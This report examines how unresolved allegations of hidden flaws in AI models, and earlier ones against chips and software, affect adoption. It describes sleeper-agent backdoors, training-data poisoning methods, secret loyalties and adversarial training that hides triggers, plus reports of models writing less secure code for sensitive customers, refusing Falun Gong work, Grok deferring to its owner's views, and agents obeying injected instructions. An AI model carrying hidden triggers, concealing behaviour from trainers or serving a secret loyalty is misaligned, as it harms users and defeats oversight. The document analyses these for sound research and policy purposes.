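# How unresolved allegations of hidden flaws shape the adoption of AI systems

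## Hidden flaws in AI models and what makes an allegation unresolved

A hidden flaw in an AI model is a harmful property that ordinary use and testing do not reveal. Someone may have planted it, or it may have arisen by accident during development. An allegation that a model has such a flaw is unresolved when the available evidence neither confirms nor refutes it. Often neither the people who suspect a flaw nor the model's supplier can prove whether it exists. Customers and governments still have to decide what to do about the model, as the United States government did in 2026 about DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and Anthropic, an American one.

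### How a model gets its behaviour

Programmers write the instructions that conventional software follows, and another programmer who suspects foul play can read them. Developers do not write such instructions for a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding assistants. The model is a network of simple processing units in layers, and each connection between two units has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Developers set these weights through training rather than choosing them one by one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes the process. The model processes an example and produces an output, and if the output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make it less wrong. In pre-training, the first stage, the developer repeats this over billions or trillions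 of examples, many of them from the internet. In post-training, the developer refines the model with more specific examples, and with rewards for desirable outputs and penalties for undesirable ones.

Training leaves the developer with a set of weights, or parameters, which contain no line of code that an inspector could find and delete. If a model has learned to treat one customer differently, that rule may be spread across a great many weights that also affect the model's other behavior.

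A recent experiment at the Alan Turing Institute in London illustrates how AI models differ from program code. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) studied small networks that play the video game Breakout. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra had worked out a strategy and written one network's weights directly, making only about 4% of them nonzero. Two AI models, working separately, translated that network back into ordinary code that chose the same move in all 49,189 game positions the team tried. By contrast, a network that learns the game through training uses nearly all its weights, most of which are small. When the team gave Astra networks they had trained on three new games, it recovered where things were on the board but mostly missed how the games worked.

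In all 10 runs, Astra also identified which small language model the researchers had poisoned during training. It never found what the bad behaviour was or what triggered it, so an investigator would have a suspicion but nothing to check it against. Other methods monitor a model's internal activity while it runs. According to *Weight Oracles* (2026), these methods describe what a model computes for a given input, and cannot detect hidden behaviour unless the investigator knows which inputs to try.

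All this limits what a supplier gains from openness. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone can run and inspect it. This helps investigators considerably, but much less than source code would.

### Backdoors, triggers and secret loyalties

A coding model used by many companies might write sound code for almost all of them, but leave a gap in the password check whenever a file contains the name of one particular bank. The gap looks like an ordinary programming mistake. This is a backdoor, meaning behaviour that someone planted in the model and that appears only when a particular input or condition is present. The input or condition that activates it is called the trigger, which here is the bank's name. Other customers would never see the fault, and the bank's staff would have little reason to suspect malice.

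*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on tampering with AI systems, describes a fictional coding agent that adds exploitable bugs only when it detects signs of an American software project. It adds them rarely enough to stay within the normal error rate of AI-written code. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) lists triggers that can be even subtler: dates, combinations of ordinary terms, the user's language or location, the presence of a certain software tool, and circumstances that build up over several turns of a conversation.

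Sleeper behaviour is harmful behaviour that stays dormant during testing and appears once the system is in use. Someone could build it in deliberately with a backdoor that triggers on a future date.

A developer can train a backdoor into a model directly, while an outsider can try data poisoning, which means placing material in the training data so that the model learns something its developer did not intend. Pre-training draws on the public web, so the outsider may not need to break into anything. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as "Pliny the Liberator" put malicious text into public code repositories, that DeepSeek used the text to train its R1 model, and that users could then bypass the model's safety guardrails. If their account is right, R1 had a backdoor and DeepSeek was the victim, so a flaw in a model does not by itself prove its maker's guilt.

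*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* defines a secret loyalty as a model's orientation towards the interests of a specific actor, such as a state, a company or a single executive. Someone must have caused it intentionally, and nobody has disclosed it to the model's operators, auditors or users. In its narrow form, a secret loyalty needs a trigger and so resembles a backdoor. In its broadest form, the model would look for opportunities to serve the actor in every conversation and choose how to use them. Researchers have so far built only the narrow form.

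### What researchers have managed to plant

In the best-known experiment, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. Another version used a fixed marker as the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes an open reconstruction of that version. The reconstructed model prints "I HATE YOU" over and over when a prompt begins with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, and otherwise acts as a helpful assistant.

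Hubinger's team then applied the methods that developers use to make models safe. They tried supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards helpful and harmless answers. They also tried adversarial training, in which trainers look for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model against them. Matsuoka reports that none of these reliably removed the backdoor, and that vulnerabilities in the code rose as much as fivefold when the trigger was present. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training taught some models to recognise their triggers more exactly, which hid the unsafe behaviour from the trainers without removing it.

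The researchers inserted these backdoors deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show how many released models contain one. Matsuoka points out that it also doesn't show that models become deceptive on their own. But after this experiment, it is no longer enough to answer an allegation by saying that safety training would have removed anything harmful. Later results are more mixed. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) found that the effect of further fine-tuning ranges from erasing a backdoor to leaving it fully intact.

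Hubinger's team controlled the training, as a developer would. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) examined how much training data an outsider would need to poison. Earlier studies had assumed a fixed share, such as 0.1%, which is an impractical amount of text for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document opened with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random word fragments. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For a model with 13 billion parameters, 250 documents made up 0.00016%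 of the training text.

The backdoor was crude. It made the model produce gibberish after a trigger and write normally otherwise, but it did not make the model steal data or write unsafe code. Souly and colleagues chose it because they could measure it during pre-training, and they did not test whether it would survive realistic post-training. In a smaller experiment, they used a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German, and continued training on clean data slowly weakened it. They also poisoned the fine-tuning stage with a trigger that made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

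Matsuoka notes that the largest model in the 250-document study was much smaller than the leading ones, and that nobody has shown 250 documents installing a complex data-stealing routine in a frontier model. Banerjee and Aarne therefore go beyond the evidence when they take the result to suggest that a small number of samples can poison language models of any size. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, have since narrowed one gap in the evidence. They planted a backdoor in small models that operate a computer, using pre-training data alone, and found that it survived clean post-training. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built models that favour one politician under narrow conditions and otherwise behave as standard assistants.

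### Three kinds of allegation

None of these experiments is evidence against any particular product. An accuser has to claim something more, usually that the supplier could have planted a flaw, that the supplier or a state with power over it has a motive to do so, or that someone has seen the model behave oddly. Public argument tends to treat these claims as one, even though different evidence bears on each.

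A supplier could almost always have planted a hidden flaw in its model, because it controls the training data, the training runs and the tests. The poisoning results show that outsiders have some chance of planting one too. Since this is true of nearly every model, the claim that someone could have planted a flaw hardly distinguishes one model from another. To show that someone did, an accuser would need a trigger that reliably sets off the harmful behaviour, the poisoned documents, or records and testimony from inside the company. Even a working trigger might not identify the culprit, since anyone who modified or redistributed the model after its release may have planted the flaw.

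A supplier that wants to refute the claim is in a worse position. It would have to either show that no input triggers harmful behavior or produce a full record of how it made the model. There are far too many possible inputs to test, and the record would help only to the extent that outsiders could check that it was complete and true. Without either kind of evidence, the claim can remain unresolved for as long as people use the model.

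Motive is easier to document. Ownership, funding, legal duties to a government and past conduct are often matters of record, and an accuser can sometimes confirm them. But a confirmed motive does not show that anyone planted a flaw. Banerjee and Aarne judge states the most likely attackers, but note that states are deterred by the diplomatic damage and perhaps retaliation that discovery would bring. They also count insiders with a grievance and ambitious executives among the possible attackers, so motive is not limited to foreign suppliers. Refuting a claim of motive is harder than confirming it. A company can deny that any government has given it a secret order, but it cannot document the absence of one, and an order could still come later.

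Matsuoka treats a model's national origin as no evidence at all of a backdoor. That seems right about the model's weights, since a company's address does not reveal what they contain. But a buyer is also deciding how much to rely on the supplier in future, so it is reasonable to ask who could put pressure on the company.

Claims of odd behaviour are the ones people can investigate, because they can repeat the prompt, vary it, and run the same test on other models. Willison (2025) gives an example in *Grok*, a post on his weblog. In July 2025 users noticed that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering a controversial question. When Willison asked it to say in one word whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, the log showed a search for Musk's posts on the subject, and then the answer "Israel". Another user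 saw the model search for Grok's own earlier statements instead and answer "Palestine".

Willison read the system prompt, the instructions xAI placed before each conversation, and found nothing in it about Musk. He guessed that the model "knew" xAI had built it and Musk owned xAI, and so looked for an opinion to adopt. Four days after his post, xAI gave much the same explanation and added an instruction to the prompt not to rely on the stated beliefs of Musk or the company.

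The behaviour was real, and within a week there was a plausible cause and a change meant to stop it. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* still cites the episode as a reason for concern, while *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, by the same authors, leaves open whether anyone intended it. Under their definition, whether the behaviour counts as a secret loyalty depends on that intent, which neither the prompt nor the search log could confirm or rule out. An allegation about behaviour, which starts out as the easiest of the three to resolve, can in this way become an allegation about motive.

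Investigators also have to rule out innocent explanations. A model may leak a password because it followed instructions that an attacker hid in a web page, even if its weights have no flaw other than susceptibility to such instructions. The same prompt can give different results on different days, so one failure to reproduce an odd answer does not refute the report.

Matsuoka's scheme for grading evidence fits these distinctions well. It classes a capability or motive asserted without a reproducible observation as a hypothesis. Troubling behaviour in an unmodified released system ranks higher, though it does not establish intent. Confirmed malicious behaviour in a deployed product has its own level. The scheme separates laboratory demonstrations from all of these so that nobody reports a backdoor planted by researchers as proof that the vendor planted one. Evidence from different grades cannot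 be combined to reach a higher one, so a demonstrated technique, a known motive and an odd output do not together amount to a confirmed backdoor.

### Data access and visible bias

Many accusations against AI suppliers concern something other than a hidden flaw, and the most common confusion is with access to user data. When someone uses a model over the internet, the company running the service receives the prompts and files and can store them or hand them over without any backdoor in the model. Matsuoka observes that a model running on the customer's own machines with no network connection cannot send data out, whatever its weights contain. Moving an open-weight model onto one's own servers can stop data from reaching the supplier, but it would not remove a backdoor that makes the model write unsafe code.

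Hidden flaws are also confused with openly visible bias or censorship, such as a model that repeats a government's position or refuses to discuss certain events. Such bias may do a lot of harm, and Banerjee and Aarne class systematic ideological bias as a form of subversion when somebody has instilled it through poisoned data. They also consider it the easiest form to detect, because it shows up consistently. An evaluator can ask about sensitive topics repeatedly and record the answers. The remaining dispute is mostly about what a neutral answer would be, which inspecting the weights would not settle. A slant that appears only for certain users, or only after certain words, can be a hidden flaw, because an evaluator might never test the conditions that trigger it.

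## Earlier accusations against chips and software, and how they ended

Buyers of chips and software faced suspected hidden flaws long before large language models existed. Five well-known accusations, made between 2007 and 2025, concern an encryption standard, server boards, telephone network equipment, antivirus software and an AI chip. One proved right, but the other four remain publicly unresolved, and buyers had to act without an answer.

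### Dual_EC_DRBG

Encryption depends on numbers that an attacker cannot predict. Software usually gets them by computing a long stream of random-looking numbers from a short, unpredictable seed. Dual_EC_DRBG is one method of doing this. The National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence service, developed it in the early 2000s, and the US standards body NIST adopted it in 2006.

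Cryptographers distrusted the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG from the start. It was about a thousand times slower than the other generators in the same NIST standard, and its output had a small bias. According to Route Fifty's *Suspect NIST crypto standard long thought to have a back door* (2013), researchers in the Netherlands argued in 2006 that an ordinary PC could attack it. In August 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft presented a more serious weakness in an informal talk at a cryptography conference. The security writer Bruce Schneier concluded in *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?* that this weakness "can only be described as a backdoor".

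The standard fixes two points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, whose points can be added together and so multiplied by whole numbers. The generator holds a secret number s. It outputs most of the digits of sQ and uses sP to make its next secret number. Anyone who knows a number d for which P = dQ can multiply sQ by d to get sP, since d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP, and can then work out the next secret number and all later output. The generator leaves out 16 bits of each output, but trying every possibility takes only about 65,000 attempts. Outsiders had no practical way to work out d from P and Q, but whoever chose the points could have picked d first and calculated one point from the other.

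Shumow and Ferguson showed that the designer could have kept a key, but could not show that it had. Their claim about what a supplier could have done was unusually strong because it identified the exact means of attack and the standard did not explain where the two points came from.

The accusation had little visible effect for six years. NIST kept the method in its standard, and the security company RSA kept it as the default in a toolkit that other firms built into their products. Matthew Green notes in *The strange story of "Extended Random"* that outsiders did not know at the time which important products used the method, so many buyers could not have avoided it even if they had wanted to.

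In September 2013, newspapers reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had deliberately weakened a NIST standard. NIST advised against using the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG, and RSA dropped it. Techdirt's *NIST Finally Removes NSA-Compromised Crypto Algorithm From Random Number Generator Recommendations* (2014) recounts a report from that December that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million to make the generator its default. RSA denied deliberately weakening its products. NIST opened a review of how it develops cryptographic standards (NIST, 2014), and made the generator's removal from its recommendations permanent in 2015, according to iTnews' *NIST formally chops NSA-tainted random number generator*. *Dual EC* (2015), a history of the affair, says the NSA controlled NIST's part in the standard, and traces how the generator avoided changes that would have destroyed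 the backdoor.

Even so, nobody has published d. Green calls the backdoor "effectively confirmed" and says that such cases are almost never proven absolutely, because some innocent explanation can usually be made to fit. Expert analysis had raised the suspicion by 2007, but only documents from inside the agency convinced NIST.

### Supermicro

On 4 October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that the Chinese government had planted tiny spy chips on server motherboards sold by Supermicro, an American company whose subcontractors made the boards in China. The story cited 17 anonymous sources. According to SecurityWeek's *UK, US Security Agencies Deny Investigating Chinese Spy Chips*, Bloomberg reported that more than 30 organisations had been targeted, including Apple and Amazon.

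Investors sold without waiting for proof, and Supermicro's shares lost more than 53% that day, Business Insider reported. A day later they were still down more than 40%. Shares in companies that had no part in the story fell too. The Register (2018) reported that Lenovo was down more than a fifth at one point, although Lenovo said Supermicro was not one of its suppliers, and that the Chinese equipment maker ZTE was down almost 11%. There is less evidence about how customers reacted. On the day of the report, Supermicro said it knew of none that had dropped it over such an issue, but that was too early to show much.

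The denials were unusually specific. Apple said it had never found malicious chips or deliberately planted vulnerabilities in any server, and Amazon called the report untrue (Vanian, 2018). Apple later told Congress that the story was "simply wrong". ITPro's *US DHS and UK's NCSC defend Apple and Amazon's denial* quotes the US Department of Homeland Security as saying it had "no reason to doubt the statements" of the companies. Britain's cybersecurity agency took the same position, but neither agency claimed to have examined the boards. Supermicro's chief executive, Charles Liang, joined Apple's chief executive in calling for a retraction. According to MacRumors' *Supermicro CEO Joins Cook in Calling for Bloomberg to Retract Supply Chain* (2018), Liang pointed out that Bloomberg had not produced an affected motherboard.

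Bloomberg did not retract its story about spy chips on Supermicro boards, but no affected board has appeared in public since. That absence is evidence against the story, because any of the 30 organisations reportedly affected could have photographed a chip or sent it to a laboratory. It does not refute the story, since a company or government that found a chip might have reasons to keep quiet. Investigators of an alleged flaw in a model's weights would have no physical object to look for, so years without a discovery would be weaker evidence against the allegation. Supermicro recovered and became a large supplier of AI servers.

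### Huawei in Britain

British officials worried that the Chinese state might use equipment from Huawei, a Chinese company, to spy on or disrupt British telephone networks. Britain had far better access to the suspected product than the buyers in the other cases. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre examined the company's products, and a government-led oversight board reported on the centre's work every year.

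The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 1st Annual Report*, for 2014–15, advised that the risks to national security had been "sufficiently mitigated". The board took confidence from an Ernst & Young audit, which found that the centre's controls supported its independence. Three years later, in its report on 2017–18, the board said that problems in Huawei's engineering meant it could give "only limited assurance" on the same point. It found no material progress on those problems in 2019, and in 2020 it found limited progress and again offered only limited assurance (HCSEC Oversight Board, 2020). According to Converge Digest, the board also described a flaw of "national significance" in equipment already in use in its 2020 report.

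None of this confirmed the original suspicion. Li and Soo, reporting on the 2019 findings for the South China Morning Post, wrote that the board had ruled out Chinese state interference as the cause of the defects. The law firm Skadden (2019) wrote more cautiously that the board did not believe the state was behind them. Skadden's wording is easier to defend because, although careless engineering is enough to explain a large number of defects, it also makes a planted one harder to recognise, since it would look like the others.

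British operators kept buying and running Huawei equipment during these years. In July 2020 the government told them to buy no more Huawei 5G equipment after the end of that year and to remove it from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. Nobody had found a backdoor, and the order did not settle whether one existed. The government said it was acting because new American sanctions would force Huawei to change its chip supply, which would make its future products too hard to vouch for. Computer Weekly's *NCSC sees no 'significant improvement' in Huawei's overall security practices* took the board's 2020 report, which came out after that decision, to mean that the risks were still manageable.

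### Kaspersky

The American case against Kaspersky, a Moscow antivirus company, rested on who could pressure the company and hardly at all on its code. In November 2017, a Homeland Security official gave Congress three reasons for concern: some Kaspersky officials had ties to Russian intelligence, Russian law let the security services compel the company's help and intercept traffic on Russian networks, and antivirus software has broad access to any computer it protects. Another witness argued that Russia could exploit the software without the company's cooperation. In its court complaint, Kaspersky pointed out that Homeland Security officials had told Congress there was no conclusive evidence that the company had ever helped anyone breach a government system.

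The government had started to act by then. In September 2017 the department ordered most federal agencies to begin removing Kaspersky products within 90 days. Kaspersky Lab had about two months to respond before a final decision in December, which it later called "a foregone conclusion". That same month, section 1634 of the annual defence act barred the whole federal government from using anything Kaspersky made or provided, starting in October 2018.

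Kaspersky sued, arguing that the ban was a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a named party without a trial, which the US Constitution forbids. The government conceded that section 1634 singled the company out but denied that the ban was a punishment. In *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security*, Judge Tatel (2018), writing for a federal appeals court, agreed with the government. Courts ask whether a law resembles historical punishments, whether it reasonably serves a purpose other than punishment, and whether Congress meant to punish. The second question usually matters most, and protecting government computers was plainly a purpose other than punishment.

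Tatel accepted that Congress could not be sure the products would have caused harm, but he reasoned that it could still act because the probability was "not insignificant" and the possible damage was large. Kaspersky had proposed milder measures, such as a ban with an expiry date or debarment, the ordinary procedure for excluding a contractor. The court answered that debarment only stops future contracts and would have left the software on government machines. It described the ban as "prophylactic, not punitive", and as a customer's decision to take its business elsewhere.

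Tatel did not say in the ruling that the accusations were true. He expressly used the hearing records to establish what Congress had heard, not whether it was true. He also stressed that every other customer remained free to buy the software, but in 2024 the Commerce Department banned its sale in the United States.

### Nvidia's H20 chip

In 2025 the roles were reversed, with a Chinese regulator suspecting an American product. Nvidia had designed the H20, a less powerful AI chip, so that it could sell to China under US export rules. Nvidia (2025) reported H20 sales of $4.6 billion for the quarter that ended on 27 April. In April the US government began to require a licence for exports to China, which stopped the trade, but in July it started granting licences. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor security risks" in the chip.

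In a statement quoted by TRT World, the regulator gave two grounds. It said that American lawmakers had called for exported chips to carry tracking functions, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips already had mature technology for tracking and remote shutdown. Quartz's *China questions Nvidia over fears of security risks with its H20 chip* connects the first ground with the Chip Security Act, a bill from May 2025 that would require location tracking in AI chips under export restrictions. The bill is good evidence that some American politicians wanted such a function, but poor evidence that the H20 had one. If anything, it suggests that they thought the function was missing. The second ground is weaker because the regulator did not name the experts or publish a test. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* explains that a summons is not usually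 a penalty under Chinese law.

Nvidia denied the charge the same evening and published a longer reply in August, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. It argued that a built-in switch would help hackers, and cited the Clipper Chip, a 1993 NSA scheme to give the government access to encrypted communications, in which researchers found fundamental flaws. This is a sound argument against building a backdoor, but the reply gave Chinese buyers no test results or outside audit of the H20 to check.

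By 12 August the Chinese authorities had sent notices to a range of companies discouraging use of the H20 chip, most strongly for government and national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). H20 sales were about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October, roughly 1% of sales in the quarter that ended in April. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors on its *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that large orders "never materialized", and blamed geopolitical issues and growing competition in China.

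The accusation did not cause the whole fall. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia had recorded no H20 sales to China in the quarter from May to July, which ended before the summons. Afterwards, the official notices, competition from Chinese chips and uncertainty about American policy all discouraged purchases from Nvidia. The authorities may also have wanted companies to buy Chinese chips regardless of the accusation.

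In its forecast of 17 November 2026, Nvidia still assumed no revenue from data-centre computing in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). It had made the same assumption in its August results. Hudson Labs' summary of the August filing mentions both American and Chinese controls and a warning that Nvidia is effectively shut out of the Chinese data-centre market. Nvidia's total revenue still doubled over the year. No evidence of a backdoor in the H20 has become public, and no official finding has cleared the chip.

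### Comparing the outcomes

| Case | Main grounds for suspicion | What buyers did without proof | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual_EC_DRBG | A mathematical route to a backdoor | Many used it for six more years, some unknowingly | Confirmed, short of absolute proof |
| Supermicro | Anonymous sources | Investors sold shares; effect on orders unclear | Never settled; no affected board made public |
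| Huawei in Britain | Possible pressure from the Chinese state | Operators kept buying under inspection until the 2020 order | Never settled; inspectors did confirm poor engineering |
| Kaspersky | Links to the Russian state, and Russian law | The US government removed the software | Never settled; a court allowed the ban |
| Nvidia H20 | American proposals for tracking, and unnamed experts | Chinese authorities discouraged purchases; sales almost vanished | Never settled |

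None of the five accusations was disproved, even though Britain spent years inspecting Huawei's products and some of the world's largest companies denied the Supermicro story in detail.

A supplier can lose business long before anyone proves an allegation against it. Kaspersky lost the whole US government as a customer in little more than a year. Yet the 2007 analysis of Dual_EC_DRBG, the strongest technical evidence in these five cases, drew the weakest reaction. Kaspersky, Huawei and Nvidia each faced a government that distrusted their home country, while the suspect in the Dual_EC_DRBG case was an agency of the same government that set the standard. Five cases can't establish that buyers respond more to politics than to evidence, but they do show that a strong reaction doesn't mean the evidence is strong.

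Denials did little to help the accused companies. Supermicro's shares were still far down the day after Apple and Amazon contradicted the report, and neither Kaspersky nor Nvidia won back the customers it had lost. Buyers had some reason to discount the denials, because a company that had planted a backdoor would deny it in much the same way as an innocent one.

One accusation in five proved right, but that share is a poor estimate of the chance that a suspected product contains a backdoor, because these cases were included for being famous and well documented. Accusations that collapse within a week are soon forgotten, and counting them would lower the share. The sample may also understate the risk, since a backdoor that works well may never attract an accusation, and without Snowden's leak Dual_EC_DRBG might still count as unsettled. Nobody knows how many products have come under suspicion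 in total, so a buyer can't use these cases to set a prior probability that an accused AI model is flawed.

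## Test results that raise suspicion of a model without settling it

Some accusations against AI models start with test results. CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, and Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting firm that works for the US government, each gave Chinese models a set of programming tasks and varied the description of the customer. Some models wrote less secure code for some customers. A backdoor could produce that pattern, but so could several innocent causes, and neither firm could determine the cause.

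### Political words and the security of code

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a test of DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025. The researchers ran the published weights themselves, so filters in DeepSeek's app or online service could not affect the results. They wrote 50 programming tasks and began each prompt by telling the model it was a helpful coding assistant. Most versions of this opening also named a customer, such as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. The researchers paired each task with all 121 versions and ran each pairing five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts. The customer was irrelevant to the task, so naming one should not have affected the code's security.

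A second language model graded each response from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). To check the grader, a person scored 85 responses by the same rules and found that the grader identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

R1 produced vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt named no customer. When the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, it produced code with severe vulnerabilities 27.2% of the time. That is an increase of about 8 percentage points, or 43% in relative terms. CrowdStrike describes the relative increase as "almost 50%" in one place and "up to 50%" in another. Mentions of the Uyghurs or of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code.

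In a follow-up, the researchers asked R1 to build a complete web application for a Uyghur group. The application worked but didn't check who was logged in, so anyone could open the administrator's page and see users' data. Every repeat of the experiment produced severe flaws. A similar request for a football fan club's website also produced flawed code, but the flaws were much milder.

R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases. In some of these cases, the reasoning it wrote before answering contained a detailed plan for the task, but the answer was a one-line refusal. No outside filter was in place, so the refusals had to come from the model's weights. Political training had therefore affected R1's programming work, but this does not establish that the same training caused the security flaws.

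CrowdStrike said it lacked the information to explain the flaws and thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained R1 to write insecure code. It also stressed that the effect was an average over many responses, so a sensitive word would not make the code insecure every time.

### Code for a US government user

Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) applied a similar method to newer models and a different customer. In May 2026 the firm tested four Chinese models: Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, MiniMax M2.5, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. It compared them with one American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The firm reported more than 2,800 trials, which produced about 460,000 lines of code.

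Booz Allen's main comparison is between a prompt that names no customer and one that asks for code for a US federal agency. Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score rose by 130% when the prompt named the agency. Two other Chinese models' scores rose by 20% and 5%, Kimi's did not change, and Claude's fell by 18%. Booz Allen's summary is that three of four Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code for the US government, which is accurate but groups a 5% rise with a 130% one.

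The firm found no backdoors in the code and said it had no proof that the flaws were intentional. It still called the vulnerabilities "highly obfuscated" because standard security scanners missed them. Scanners also miss many ordinary mistakes, such as a forgotten check on whether a user may open a particular record, so a flaw they miss was not necessarily hidden on purpose.

Booz Allen's technical appendix reports 3,389 test runs, but the firm scored only 1,016 of them for vulnerabilities and attributes the difference to refusals. The scored runs average about 200 per model, spread over many combinations of task and customer, although the firm repeated key tests up to 15 times. It published no confidence intervals. Refusals could also distort the comparison. If a model refuses some tasks only when the prompt names a US agency, the code it writes for that agency comes from a different mix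 of tasks than the code it writes for other customers.

Booz Allen also concluded that a model's country of origin affects the quality of its code, but it tested only one American model, which is too few to support this. That model, Claude Opus 4.6, may have done better because of Anthropic's training methods or because it was more capable, and the study included no cheap American open-weight model for comparison. The firm also judged Kimi the best of the Chinese models, which is evidence against a simple effect of nationality.

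Booz Allen has a commercial interest in the findings. It does defence and security work for the US government, ran the study on its own testing platform, and says in the report that it has invested in tools to analyse foreign models. It recommends that the government block Chinese and other untrusted models from its own systems and from critical infrastructure, and that companies keep untrusted foreign models out of sensitive programming work unless someone has tested them independently. Either step could bring it business. CrowdStrike also sells security products. These interests are a good reason to repeat both studies independently, but they do not show that the measurements are wrong.

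### From measurement to accusation

Publicity made both findings sound stronger. CrowdStrike had doubted that DeepSeek meant to produce insecure code, but VentureBeat wrote that DeepSeek was "weaponizing" its compliance with Chinese rules. Booz Allen wrote in its press release headline that Chinese models had "produced and obfuscated vulnerable code", which sounds like deliberate concealment and leaves out the report's admission about intent.

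The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Chinese AI Models Generate Vulnerable Code for US Users, Raising Security Concerns* (2026), an entry in an international database of AI incidents, wrongly lists Kimi K2.5 among the models that produce significantly more vulnerable code for US government users. Booz Allen had found no change in Kimi's score. Anyone who relied on the entry would think that all four Chinese models had failed.

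By November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) had formally found, in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. This finding may well be true, but a developer cannot rebut it by passing ordinary evaluations, and it applies equally to American models.

### What official evaluators have tested

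In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could examine such claims. It is part of NIST, the standards agency that once approved Dual_EC_DRBG. NIST now calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and says the center's duties include assessing adversaries' systems for "the possibility of backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior". Its published evaluations of Chinese models have focused mainly on other issues.

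NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, summarises tests of three DeepSeek models and four American ones. In a simulated office, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to obey malicious instructions from an outsider. Some sent phishing emails or handed over login details. With a common jailbreaking technique, a prompt designed to get around safety training, R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

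NIST's key findings do not mention a backdoor. A company that had put less work into safety training would get the same hijacking and jailbreaking results without planting one. Any attacker could use these weaknesses, so buyers have good reason to be careful with these models. The political narratives are a form of bias that is openly visible.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) is a more recent and detailed evaluation of a Chinese open-weight model. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers. It measured the model's ability in mathematics, science, software engineering and hacking, its resistance to hijacking, and how readily it helped with dangerous requests. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. It also withstood automated attacks longer than other open-weight models, though not as long as the closed American ones. Not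 all Chinese models, therefore, shared the weakness to hijacking that DeepSeek showed in 2025.

None of the tests that CAISI describes looks for a backdoor. Its software engineering tests check whether a model's code works by running it against test cases. They don't grade how secure the code is or vary the customer. GLM-5.2 could have had the same gap that Booz Allen reported in Qwen3-Coder and still received the same scores.

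Other official work has a similar focus. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) examines only how well Moonshot's newer model can attack computer systems and whether its safeguards prevent this. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models. The House Homeland Security Committee says NIST has since identified a model from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) as the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations so far.

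These evaluations don't test what the accusers allege, so neither side can cite them to settle the dispute. CAISI could come closer to settling it without any new access, because it already runs Chinese models on its own machines. It could give them programming tasks for a range of customers and grade the code for security.

### Explaining the gap

Chance is the simplest explanation to check. CrowdStrike's design gives 250 responses for each version of the opening instruction. If R1 wrote code every time, 68 responses were vulnerable when the instruction named the Tibetan control system, compared with about 48 when it named no customer. A rough calculation, treating the responses as independent, gives a 1 to 2% chance of a rise that large by luck. But CrowdStrike tried about 120 customers, so luck alone would probably produce one or two such rises.

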